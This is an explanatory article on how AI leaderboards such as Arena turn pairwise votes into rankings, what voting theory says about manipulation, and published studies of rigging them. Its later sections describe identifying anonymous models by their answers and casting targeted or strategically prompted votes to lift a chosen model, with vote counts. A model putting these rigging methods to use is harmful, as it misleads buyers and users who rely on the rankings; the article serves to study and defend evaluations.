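# Manipulation-Resistant Rankings for AI Models: Voting Theory, Tournament Design and Leaderboard Gaming

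## How votes become an AI ranking and who gains by distorting it

An AI leaderboard is a public list that ranks AI models from best to worst. Organisers build these lists in three main ways: they ask people to vote between two models' answers, average each model's scores over a set of test tasks, or have AI programs play matches against one another. Buyers consult the lists when they choose a model, and Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, point to investors and technology companies that treat a high place as a credible sign of quality. A high place is therefore worth money, and it is possible to get one without building a better model. How far a ranking rule can prevent this is a question for voting theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and for the theory of tournaments.

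Arena is the most prominent AI ranking based on votes. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley, and later operated as LMArena. It is a preference arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. On 22 November 2026, its main text leaderboard listed 427 models, using 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

### The path of one vote

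A visitor to Arena types a request, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose this format in *Chatbot Arena* because a large crowd will not apply one grading scale consistently, but almost anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. The visitor can pick either answer, declare a tie, or mark both as bad, and can keep chatting first if the choice is hard. The site reveals the names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are known do not count towards the ranking, and the site draws a new pair after every vote. Chiang and colleagues also used keywords to remove conversations that mention a model or its maker, since an answer that identifies its model defeats the anonymity.

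The visitor does not choose which two models appear. In the 2024 design, each pair's chance of appearing was proportional to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about that pair. Under the looser current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, publicly available models typically have equal chances, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". At least one model in every battle must be publicly available, and in at least 20% of battles both must be. Arena lists a new model once it has at least 1,000 votes and its score has settled. Spread over many opponents, those votes leave a modest amount of data for each pair, typically tens to hundreds of votes according to Hays and colleagues.

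### From votes to scores

To turn the votes into one list, Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each AI model gets a single strength number, its Bradley-Terry score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often one beats the other. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predicted win rates. Arena displays scores on the scale used in chess, where the formula becomes 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)). A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of battles, and a lead of 400 points about 91%.

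Nobody observes the scores directly. The fit looks for the set of scores under which the recorded votes would have been most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. In practice this means choosing the scores that maximise the sum, over all votes, of

w × ln P(winner beats loser),

where Arena treats a tie as half a win and half a loss. The weight w is one divided by the chance of drawing that pair. Without it, a model that the site often matched against weak opponents would count differently from one that it often matched against strong ones. With it, the fit aims at the scores that would result if every pair met equally often.

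An example shows what this procedure rewards. Voters compare three models, A, B and C, in pairs, casting 100 votes on each pair. A beats B 52–48, A beats C 60–40, and B beats C 70–30.

| Model | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins | Fitted score (C = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 48 | – | 70 | 118 | 115 |
| A | – | 52 | 60 | 112 | 100 |
| C | 40 | 30 | – | 70 | 0 |

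B ranks first, although more voters preferred A when comparing the two directly. The fitted scores make each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, so when every pair has the same number of votes, a model with more total wins gets a higher score, whatever the result of any particular pairing. B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. With equal votes per pair, the Borda count, a voting rule that adds up each candidate's wins over all others, gives the same order. The fitted scores predict that B beats A 52% of the time, the reverse of the recorded result, because three scores on a single scale cannot reproduce the results of all three pairings.

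Whether this is a mistake depends on what the list is for. Someone choosing only between A and B should probably want A, but someone who wants the model that does best against the whole field has a reason to choose B.

### Why Arena gave up Elo

Arena did not always fit all the votes at once. When Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, launched the site, they used Elo ratings, the system that chess organisations use for players. Elo relies on the same win-probability curve but updates after each game:

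new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted result),

where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. An unexpected win moves the rating a lot and an expected one moves it little.

Under Elo, the order of the games affects the ratings. Suppose two models start at 1,000, with K at 32, and each beats the other once. The model that won first ends on about 998.5 and the one that won second on about 1,001.5, despite their identical records. This makes some sense for chess players, since people improve and recent games are better evidence, but an AI model with fixed weights does not improve between battles. Arena found the ratings so variable that it began averaging them over 1,000 random reorderings of the votes, and in December 2023 it switched to the Bradley-Terry fit. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) state in *Statistical Extensions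 of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that where a true score exists, the fit on all votes converges to it and the running Elo score does not. The switch also affects gaming, because the last votes before publication carry extra weight under Elo, while the timing of a vote makes no difference in a single fit.

The ranking method assumes that models stay the same, which outsiders cannot always check for models that a company hosts itself. Arena at first pooled the votes on two dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When it separated them, the versions scored 1,201 and 1,152. The versions may really have differed, but Arena also considered that its users or their prompts might have changed in the meantime.

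### What a confidence interval covers

A score from a finite number of votes depends partly on chance, so Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval around each one. If new votes were collected many times and an interval computed each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the score that unlimited votes would give. Chiang and colleagues computed the intervals with a method that is valid for large samples even where the Bradley-Terry formula does not describe voters exactly.

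In the three-model example, B leads A by about 14 points. With 100 votes per pair, the 95% interval for that lead runs from roughly 42 points behind to 71 ahead, so B's first place could easily be chance. With 10,000 votes per pair in the same proportions, the interval would run from about 9 to 20 points ahead. More votes would thus confirm B's first place, though A would still win their direct battles. Collecting more votes reduces the effect of luck but not the effect of the choice of rule.

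Arena converts the interval on each model's score into a range of possible ranks, which it calls the rank spread. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, and its worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's release of its ranking code, includes a table of ten leading models in which Grok 4 is third, with a score of 1,093 and an interval from 1,078 to 1,108. Under Arena's rule, its rank among those ten could be anything from second to eighth.

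Even so, the published list gives every model its own position, and readers tend to look at that. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard with 1,527 points, 7 more than the runner-up, which corresponds to winning about 51% of battles between the two. In the category for software and IT services, Arena (2026) listed the top two models one point apart. Gaps this small are attractive to anyone who wants to move a model up a place. The interval doesn't protect against manipulation because it measures only the random error in sampling honest votes, and a thousand dishonest votes would narrow it around the wrong score.

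### Rankings without voters

Much of the field still relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, and scores each model by its average over the tasks. Benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, and no one can manipulate them by casting votes. But, as Chiang and colleagues note, a fixed set of questions can end up in training data.

Because such averages are uncertain, whoever runs the test can also influence the ranking by choosing when to stop. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) studied evaluators who check the standings as results come in and stop once they look decisive. Standard intervals for a model's rank assume that the evaluator looks only once, after a number of tasks fixed in advance. In a simulation with six equally accurate models and 200 looks, intervals with a nominal error rate of 5% were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs. Khosravi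 and Huo construct intervals that stay valid at every look, provided that the evaluator fixes the set of models beforehand and, on a fixed benchmark, runs the tasks in random order. Their method does not cover pairwise votes, but the same concern seems to apply to any arena that lists a model when its score appears stable.

In a tournament, AI programs compete in a game or another contest whose rules determine the winner. The organiser chooses a format, such as a knockout or a round robin (everyone plays everyone), and converts the results into a final order. The conversion can be the same as in a preference arena, and Arena's code includes worked examples for professional basketball seasons and Super Smash Bros. tournaments. Unlike in a preference arena, the participants directly influence each other's results.

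### Four parties and what each controls

Voters control the prompts they type, the answers they pick and, to a large extent, how often they vote, since Arena invites users to cast as many votes as they like. A voter may be a fan of one company or work for it. Anonymity is the main obstacle, because a partisan first has to work out which model wrote which answer. But the favoured model does not have to appear in the battle. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that the fit connects all the scores, so a vote on any pair can shift the rank of a model outside that pair. In the three-model table, if seven of the people who preferred B to C had voted for C, B's total would drop to 111 and A would take first place with 112, without any change in A's own battles.

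Producers, the companies and groups that submit models, decide how many models to enter, which versions, when, and what data to train them on. Arena lets them test several unreleased versions under codenames before choosing one to publish. Hays and colleagues model producers as wanting to lead in some class that matters to customers, such as open-weight models (those that anyone can download) or models below a certain price. This would explain why companies enter models that have no chance of ranking first overall. Producers can also change rivals' positions just by adding an entry. In the example, A leads B 52–48 without C, but B leads once C is entered. Arena's weighting corrects for how often each pair of models meets, but not for which models are entered.

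Contestants are the programs in a tournament and the teams that run them. They control how well they play in each match, which is harmless unless the format makes a loss worth more than a win, or two contestants can fix a result and share the gains.

The organiser controls nearly everything else, including which pairs meet, which votes to discard, which formula to fit, and when a model appears and is retired. Arena reserves the right to retire models, for example when a newer version exists or when several producers offer cheaper and strictly better ones. It can also change which battles count towards a ranking. On 26 October 2026, it began including image battles from its agent mode in the image ranking, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). An honest organiser needs these powers to keep a list usable, and most uses will be routine. But each power can still alter the order, so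 it matters who pays the organiser.

Arena's paying customers include the producers it ranks. In September 2025 it launched a commercial service, AI Evaluations, which it said would give AI labs, other businesses and developers detailed evaluations based on its users' feedback, samples of the underlying data and guaranteed delivery times. In January 2026 the company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, with annualised revenue of $30 million. By June, Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported $100 million in annualised revenue from the evaluation service. On 8 October Arena announced a further $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, as the Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) gives the same figures. Lightspeed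 Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the round.

A company in this position has reasons to please its customers, but also a strong reason not to favor them, because the service would lose much of its value if people stopped trusting the list. Arena has promised to evaluate all models by the same method "with no preferential treatment", and to keep the public leaderboard free. Outsiders can only partly test the promise of equal treatment. They can check the formula because the ranking code is public, but they can't recompute the current list in full because Arena releases only a fraction of the votes.

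## What voting theory says about rankings that cannot be manipulated

Even if the organiser is honest and publishes every vote, voters can distort the ranking if they can sometimes gain by voting against their own judgement. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by voting dishonestly, whatever everyone else does. With such a rule, the organiser wouldn't need to worry about voters' motives. In the 1970s voting theorists proved that very few rules are strategyproof, and most of those would make poor leaderboards.

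### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the central result, which covers rules that pick a single winner, without using chance, from ballots on which each voter ranks all the options. As Mossel and Rácz (2011) state it in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, any such rule that can elect at least three different options and is not a dictatorship is manipulable. This means that for some set of ballots, some voter would get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

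The theorem applies only when at least three options can win. With two, majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it. The theorem also excludes dictatorships, which are strategyproof because the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else has any influence. Finally, it assumes that voters may hold any preferences.

The Condorcet winner is the option that beats every other head to head. An example with three voters shows why any rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one can be manipulated. Voter 1 ranks the options A, B, C, voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majorities form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner, but the rule still has to elect an option. If it elects A, voter 2's last choice, voter 2 can put C above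 B. C then beats both A and B by two votes to one, so the rule elects C, voter 2's second choice. If the rule elects B instead, voter 3 can do the same, and if it elects C, voter 1 can.

The general proof extends this to rules that do not follow majorities. Suppose that x wins, and one voter then changes their ballot without moving anything above x. Under a strategyproof rule, x must still win. Suppose y won instead. If the voter had ranked y above x on the first ballot, they would have gained by lying, so they must have ranked x above y. They still rank x above y on the second ballot, because the change moved nothing above x. But then a voter whose true ranking was the second ballot would gain by submitting the first. Therefore, when all voters rank the same two options at the top, the winner depends only on which of the two each voter prefers.

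A group of voters is decisive if it gets its way whenever all its members prefer one option to another and everyone else disagrees. The whole electorate is decisive. We can split any decisive group in two and give each part one of the three ballots of the circle, with the third going to the remaining voters. Whichever option wins, one part gets its way against everyone else, so that part is decisive by itself. Repeating this step leaves a single decisive voter, who is a dictator.

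### Rules that use chance

*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) examined whether adding chance to a voting rule could prevent manipulation. Under such a rule, the ballots determine each option's probability of winning, and a voter manipulates it by casting a false ballot that raises the expected value of the outcome by that voter's own valuation. Some rules cannot be manipulated in this way. One draws a ballot at random and elects its first choice. Another draws two options at random and decides between them by majority vote. A false ballot can affect the second rule's result only if it reverses the voter's true order of the two options drawn, and then it can only make the result worse for that voter.

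Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule is a lottery over rules in which either only one voter's ballot counts or only two fixed options can win. If a voter swaps two neighbouring options, x and y, on a ballot, every other option's chance of winning must stay the same, or some voter would make the swap just to change that chance. The swap can therefore only move probability between x and y. Gibbard showed that the amount moved is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on that voter's ballot and one that depends only on how all the voters rank x against y. The first part corresponds to the rules with one influential voter, and the second to the rules with two possible winners.

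These lotteries would not help someone much in choosing a model. In the three-model example, drawing a pair at random and taking the majority winner elects A two times in three and B one time in three. But on a list of 427 models, a model that beat all its rivals would win only if it was drawn, which would happen 2 times in 427.

Another lottery comes closer to what arenas do. It draws one of the 300 votes at random and elects the model chosen in that vote. B then wins with probability 118/300, A with 112/300 and C with 70/300, in proportion to their total wins. This rule is strategyproof because someone who prefers B to C but votes for C only moves 1/300 of the probability from B to C. If the model with the most wins is always elected instead, the rule is no longer strategyproof, because the same false vote may put A ahead of B. A supporter of A would gladly accept a slightly better result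 for C in exchange.

### Arrow's theorem and the influence of other models

A leaderboard ranks every entry, not just the winner. Arrow's impossibility theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, covers rules that turn ranked ballots into an order of three or more options. It shows that only a dictatorship meets two conditions for every possible set of ballots. The first is that if every voter ranks x above y, the final order does too. The second, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the final order of x and y depends only on how voters rank those two against each other.

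The reason is much the same as before. Independence requires the rule to rank each pair using only the votes on that pair, but majorities can be circular, so the pairwise results may not fit into one order. Giving the decision to a smaller group doesn't solve this until the group is a single voter, whose own ranking has no circles.

Arena's ranking violates independence. In the three-model example, changing seven votes between B and C is enough to swap A and B, and so is removing C. (Strictly, Arrow's condition concerns changed ballots over a fixed set of options, but for a leaderboard the two problems are close relatives.)

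Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, measured the effect of removing models on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. They deleted one family of models at a time, refitted the scores, and compared the order of the remaining models, some of which moved by as many as four places. When they deleted single models instead, 42% of the others turned out to rank at least one place higher because some particular model was present. Deleting votes also adds noise, so for comparison they deleted equal numbers of randomly chosen votes. For 38% of models, the effect of a single model was larger than any produced by random deletion in five trials. The formula produces these shifts on ordinary votes, without any manipulation.

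Independence is not obviously desirable in a leaderboard. To satisfy it, a site would have to ignore every battle against C when ordering A and B, which would discard most of its evidence because each pair has so few votes. If a single scale of quality explained all the votes, the battles against C would be good evidence about A and B, and with enough votes C's presence would not affect their order. Some of the instability therefore comes from having few votes. The rest arises because a single scale does not fit the votes, and collecting more of them will not remove it.

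### Why the Bradley-Terry order is the Borda order

Hays and colleagues prove that the two orders always agree when every pair has the same number of votes, and credit the theorem to Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues.

Let s be the number of votes per pair, R_j the score of model j, and W_j its total wins. Write p(d) for the chance, under the Bradley-Terry formula, that a model with a lead of d wins. If R_j rises slightly, the sum of log-probabilities that the fit maximises changes at the rate

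W_j − s × Σ p(R_j − R_l),

where the sum runs over all the other models l. This is model j's actual wins minus its predicted wins. At the maximum the rate must be zero for every model, since otherwise a small change in some score would improve the fit. Therefore

W_j = s × Σ p(R_j − R_l).

If model j has a higher score than model k (R_j > R_k), it has a larger lead over any third model and so a higher predicted win rate against it. In direct battles between j and k, j's predicted win rate is above one half and k's is below it. Every term in j's sum is therefore larger than the matching term in k's, so W_j > W_k. By the same argument, models with equal scores have equal totals. Ranking by R therefore gives the same order as ranking by W, and the scores add only the distances between models.

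A ranking of this kind therefore has the Borda count's weaknesses, including that it can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first. In the three-model example, A is the Condorcet winner, but B comes first. Rules that always rank a Condorcet winner first would put A first, but they can be manipulated too, as the three-voter case shows.

The proof fails when some pairs have more votes than others. Each term in the sum then has its own multiplier, so a model can collect many wins from frequent battles against weak opponents without earning a high score. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that, in general, the fit minimises the average mismatch between actual and predicted preferences, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If a single scale describes the voters exactly, the fit can match every compared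 pair at once, and the weights do not affect what it recovers in the long run. Otherwise, the weighting makes the fit more accurate on common pairs and less accurate on rare ones.

This can change who comes first. Suppose the percentages in the three-model example stay the same, but A and B meet 1,000 times while the other two pairs still have 100 votes each. The direct result now carries more weight in the fit, and A leads B by about 10 points on the chess scale. A moves ahead once its pairing with B has more than 250 votes. Arena's weighting is meant to prevent this, and here it would return B to first place.

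Some rankings make no such correction. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024), which compared ranking methods for language models, found that the methods largely agreed when matches were evenly spread, but that Elo and Bradley-Terry could perform worse when matchups were heavily skewed.

### How far the theorems reach in an arena

Arena's visitors never submit a ranked ballot, but *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) still covers them, because it derives its result about ballots from a broader theorem on procedures with any set of permitted moves. Under that theorem, unless one person dictates the outcome or only two outcomes are possible, some participant will lack a move that is best regardless of what the others do. For example, a supporter of A who recognises B and C in a battle helps A by voting against whichever is A's closer rival, and that depends on how other people vote.

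In a single battle, a voter chooses between two models and cannot lose by being honest. Someone who cares only about the order of B and C should vote for the one they prefer, since that raises its total relative to the other's. The incentive to lie appears when the site adds up the battles and the voter cares about a third model. Drawing the pairs at random does not remove this incentive, because an arena draws millions of pairs and counts them all towards every model's place. Gibbard's random-pair rule is strategyproof because only the two models drawn can win. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extended the analysis of chance to procedures without ranked ballots, so the simpler voting format does not remove the incentive either.

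In some respects, the theorems are too pessimistic about arenas. They assume voters know which options they are choosing between, so they don't account for the protection offered by keeping the models anonymous.

In another respect, these results are too optimistic, because they assume that each person casts one ballot, while Arena invites people to vote as often as they like. In *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, Conitzer and Walsh discuss rules under which nobody gains by voting more than once, and report that these are even more limited than strategyproof rules.

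Conitzer and Walsh also review the standard ways around the theorems. If all the options lie on a line and every voter likes options less the further they are from that voter's favourite, electing the median voter's favourite is strategyproof and always picks a Condorcet winner. This might work for a tax rate, but AI models differ in accuracy, style, speed and much else, and an organiser cannot make people's preferences fit a line. Rejecting the votes that don't fit would only force some people to misreport.

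A different approach is to publish a set of winners. Some such rules are strategyproof under particular assumptions about how voters compare sets, but only if nobody has to pick one winner from the set. Arena's rank spreads similarly leave close contests open, but it also publishes a single order, which makes manipulation possible again.

### How often manipulation works, and how hard it is to find

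The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that manipulation is possible for some set of ballots. Such sets might be so rare that nobody need care. Ehud Friedgut and colleagues ruled this out for elections with three options in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011). They showed that if a rule is far from being a dictatorship or having only two possible winners, a random lie by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability. Mossel and Rácz extended the result to any larger number of options. For n voters and k options, they proved that at least a fraction

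ε^15 / (10^39 × n^67 × k^166)

of all possible sets of ballots is manipulable, where ε is the share of outcomes one would have to change to make the rule strategyproof.

With 1,000 voters and 10 options, that guarantee is below one in 10^400, which is too small to be of practical use. Mossel and Rácz say their bound is not tight and that they did not try to optimise it. The bound is important for its form, which means that the fraction can shrink as a power of the number of voters and options, but not exponentially. Making an election bigger therefore does not remove opportunities for manipulation as quickly as one might have hoped. The calculation also assumes that every ranking is equally likely, which is not true of real voters' preferences.

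A group's chance of manipulating a vote depends mostly on its size relative to the electorate. Conitzer and Walsh describe a result that covers a very large class of voting rules, under some assumptions about how votes are distributed. As the electorate grows, a group much smaller than the square root of the number of voters almost never has an opportunity to change the outcome, and a much larger group almost always does. With a million voters, the dividing line would be around a thousand. The group would probably need to be larger than this where models clearly differ in quality, because the better model's lead grows in proportion to the number of votes. In simulated attacks on Arena's released votes, Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of manipulations needed grew roughly in line with the size of the dataset.

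Even if opportunities to manipulate a vote are common, voters might be unable to find them. *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) proposed this as a defence. It presented a rule under which computing the winner is quick but working out a successful lie is NP-complete. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The rule scores an option by adding up the head-to-head victories of all the options it beats. A change low down on a ballot can therefore affect scores further up in ways that are hard to trace.

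The same paper showed that many standard rules offer no such protection. Under the Borda count, a single manipulator can put their favourite first and fill each following place with any option that will not overtake it. If this fails, no other ballot would make the favourite win. But for two manipulators acting together, finding the best pair of ballots is NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult as the NP-complete problems.

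But NP-hardness describes the worst case, and a manipulator only has to solve the case at hand. For the Borda count, Conitzer and Walsh describe a simple procedure in which each manipulator puts the favourite first and ranks the rest in increasing order of their current scores. This never takes more than one manipulator beyond the smallest number that could succeed, so a group that lacks the computing power to find the perfect plan can make up for it by recruiting one more person. Other rules that are hard to manipulate in theory have also been manipulated in experiments, some with hundreds of options.

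Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, generalised the objection. They proved that for rules that treat all options alike, manipulable sets of ballots are so common that computational difficulty cannot completely stop manipulators from finding them. A manipulator does not need a clever algorithm, since randomly reshuffling four neighbouring options on a ballot works with non-negligible probability. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, give the same caution about their own proof that choosing which test tasks to train on is NP-hard under some averaging rules.

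A partisan voter has little to compute in a preference arena. Voters in an Arena battle have four options, and a partisan can estimate the effect of each from the public ranking code and the released votes. It takes more work to find out which models wrote the answers and to cast enough votes to matter.

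## Votes cast to move a chosen model

Someone who wants to raise a model's ranking on a preference arena has to recognise which anonymous answers are from that model, a step researchers call de-anonymisation, and then vote for them even when the other answer is better. Several groups have tested how far such votes could move a model, but only on offline copies of Arena's votes. Their results are estimates of what an undetected attack could do. There is much less evidence that anyone has carried out such an attack.

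### Recognising a model by its answers

The crudest way to identify an anonymous model is to ask its name, but Arena's keyword filter mostly blocks this. Habits of wording and length can still give a model away after its name is removed.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a simple classifier could identify a model from its answers. The researchers gave the same prompts to 22 models, collected 50 answers per model for each prompt, and trained a classifier to tell one target model's answers from a mixture of the others'. The classifier used little more than word counts. On ordinary English prompts, it was right 92% to 96% of the time for seven of the models, compared with 50% for guessing. Using only the length of an answer, accuracy was 63% to 78%. With the best type of prompt for each model, accuracy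 passed 95% for most of them.

Identifying the model behind an answer is easier than tracing an anonymous text usually is, because the attacker writes the prompt and can try it on every candidate model beforehand. Fleisig and colleagues did not use that advantage and worked with conversations that other people had already had on Arena. For open-weight models, anyone can compute how likely a given model was to produce the exact answer shown. When Fleisig and colleagues picked the answers that best fitted a model, more than 80% of the picks were correct for nearly all the open models they tried. For three closed OpenAI models, they could only compare the answer with a fresh one from the same model, and 40% to 50% of the picks were correct, against 25% by chance.

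Identifying both models in a battle is harder than spotting one target. Min and colleagues trained a classifier to choose among 25 models, and on new prompts it named the right one 79% of the time. They also tested it on 360 answers from Arena itself. It identified 328 correctly, though the 360 answers came from only three models.

A producer has a further advantage with its own model. Huang and colleagues point out that the producer knows the training data, can keep records of everything its service generates, and could train the model to leave a hidden mark in its text.

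Arenas for image generators usually show visitors a ready-made prompt, so attackers cannot choose their own. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that this offers little protection. The researchers took 280 prompts from a public image leaderboard and had 22 models generate 30 images for each. They then used an image encoder, which converts pictures into lists of numbers so that similar pictures get similar numbers. One model's images for a given prompt lie close together, so the researchers assigned each test image to the model whose average was nearest. They were right 91% of the time. With only five reference images per model, accuracy was about 85%, at a cost of roughly $5.40 per prompt. Repeating this for thousands of different prompts would cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars.

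Naseh and colleagues report 99% accuracy on the simpler question of whether one particular model made an image. Always answering "no" would be right about 95% of the time, because the target made only about one image in 22. When the attacker could generate images only with the target model, the strictest setting reached 93% accuracy, missed 35% of the target's images and wrongly flagged 6% of the others. At those rates, about two in three flagged images would come from other models. Naseh and colleagues measured only recognition, so they do not show how far such an attacker could move a model in the ranking.

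### Why a vote on two other models counts

An attacker who can recognise the target but only waits for it to appear will waste nearly all their time in a large field. If a site draws its pairs evenly from K models, each model appears in 2/K of the battles. That is about one battle in 65 with the 129 models in the voting records that Huang and Min used, and about one in 214 with the 427 models now on Arena's text list.

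The other battles are useful too, as the three-model example showed: switching seven B–C votes to C was enough to put A first.

A real attacker would normally add votes without changing existing ones. Refitting the example without weights gives the number of new votes of each kind needed to put A ahead of B.

| Kind of new vote | Number needed |
|---|---|
| A over B | 7 |
| C over B | 10 |
| A over C | 19 |

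A vote between two other models can therefore help A more than a vote for A. As under Elo, unexpected results move the scores most. The original fit gives C only a 34% chance of beating B, so each vote for C over B lowers B's score considerably. The fit already gives A a 64% chance of beating C, so another win over C adds little to A's score.

### How many votes the simulations needed

Huang and colleagues simulated the simpler plan, in which the attacker votes only on battles that seem to include the target. They started from about 1.7 million real Arena votes, added the attacker's, and refitted the scores after every 1,000 battles. They assumed the attacker recognised the target with 95% accuracy. They counted the attacker's votes separately from its interactions, which include every battle it had to request, whether or not it voted.

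| Move | Votes the model already had | Rigged votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 2,443 | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

Moving one of the top five models up or down a single place took between 163 and 3,125 votes, depending on the model. At the bottom of the list, it took 126 to 259.

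The interactions are the harder part for an attacker. At one battle a minute, eight hours a day, one person would need more than a year to complete 206,000 battles, so an attack on this scale would require automation or many helpers. If the 427 models on today's list were drawn evenly, an attacker would need nearly 670,000 battles to meet the target 3,127 times.

The published vote counts also seem to leave out votes cast on false alarms. They come to roughly one vote in 65 interactions, which is how often the target would appear among 129 models. An attacker who wrongly flags 5% of the battles without the target would raise about three false alarms for every correct detection. Votes on those false alarms would be scattered over many models and might not change the target's rank much, but the attacker would have to cast more votes and the voting record would look more unusual.

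Min and colleagues compared this plan with one that uses every battle. For each pair, their program refits the scores under every vote it could cast, then chooses the vote that most improves the target's score relative to the model ranked just above it. A simpler version doesn't need the past votes, because it estimates each vote's effect from the published scores using Elo's updating formula.

Min and colleagues also used about 1.7 million past votes, and gave the attacker 20,000 new battles in which the names of all the models were known. Voting only on the target's battles raised it by about 4 places on average, and voting on every battle raised it by about 10. Min and colleagues count every battle as a vote, so their 20,000 votes correspond to what Huang and colleagues call interactions. The two simulations agree fairly well about voting only on the target's battles, since Huang and colleagues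 needed 24,000 interactions to lift the last-placed model by 4 places.

The 10 places need some context, because the targets began at around 92nd and ended at around 82nd. It would be a mistake to read the result as 10 places anywhere on the list. But the method held up well when Min and colleagues made the conditions harder:

- When they hid the names in half of the battles, the all-battle versions still gained 4 and 6 places, while an attacker who voted only for the target and otherwise abstained gained 2.
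- When the target never appeared at all, voting on every battle still gained 5 or 6 places.
- When 100,000 honest votes arrived as well, the loss was about one place at most.

A smaller test used a classifier to identify the models instead of assuming their names were known. It covered 25 models and about 23,000 English-language votes. The version of the attack that refits the scores raised four target models by about 5 places on average. Voting only in the target's battles raised them by fewer than 2 places, even with perfect recognition.

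Fleisig and colleagues repeated the all-battle attack on their smaller set of about 100,000 votes and 55 models, allowing up to 10,000 dishonest votes. Their greedy method, which also calculates the best vote for each battle in turn, raised models by as many as 20 places and brought eight into the top five. They then tried a rule that needs no calculation, in which the attacker votes for the target if it appears and otherwise for the weaker of the two models. With this rule, the largest gain fell to 15 places, but 15 models reached the top five.

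Somewhat surprisingly, the simpler rule did better near the top, probably because votes for the weaker model bring all the scores closer together. Strong rivals lose points and weak models gain them, which helps a target that has only strong rivals left to pass. It helps a target in the middle of the list less, because the models below it are rising too.

Ten thousand votes is a tenth of that dataset, a share no attacker could reach on Arena's main text list. Two thousand votes, or 2%, were enough to move many of the models up two or three places, but 2% of the main list's 9.2 million votes would be about 185,000. The result is more worrying for Arena's smaller lists, such as code and search, which Fleisig and colleagues say are about the size of their dataset.

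### Honest votes on chosen prompts

A voter can favour a model without recognising it or lying about which answer is better, because models have different strengths and the voter chooses the prompt. Someone who wants to help a model that is unusually good at Hungarian can write every prompt in Hungarian and vote sincerely. Fleisig and colleagues call this strategic prompting.

The theorems on strategyproof rules don't apply here because they concern voters who misreport their preferences. In this case, each vote is accurate and only the mix of questions is slanted. It would also be hard to tell who is cheating, because a group of Hungarian speakers who use Arena for their own work would leave much the same record.

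To estimate the effect, Fleisig and colleagues found the language in which each model ranked highest, then added up to 10,000 battles in that language. The largest gain was again 15 places, for Reka Core with Hungarian prompts (33rd to 18th) and Llama 3.1 8B with Croatian prompts (38th to 23rd). Some models moved after only 500 added battles. Grouping prompts by features such as creativity or mathematical content, instead of by language, gave gains of up to 14 places, so a site that monitored only bursts of one language would miss other versions of the tactic.

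These figures are probably too high. The added battles were copies of existing ones, and a language qualified with as few as 20 battles. A model can lead in such a small sample by luck, and copying the sample hundreds of times magnifies the effect of that luck. New Hungarian prompts on a live site would produce new results, and some of the advantage would disappear. Fleisig and colleagues' analysis fits this explanation: the best predictor of a model's gain was the number of battles in the chosen language, and models tended to gain more when there were fewer. The method is sound where a model has a real and lasting specialty, but 15 places should be treated as an upper estimate.

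Slanted prompts can also bias evaluations beyond the ranking. Fleisig and colleagues note that if developers later reuse an arena's prompts to test new models offline, the tests will favour models that resemble the one the attacker was helping.

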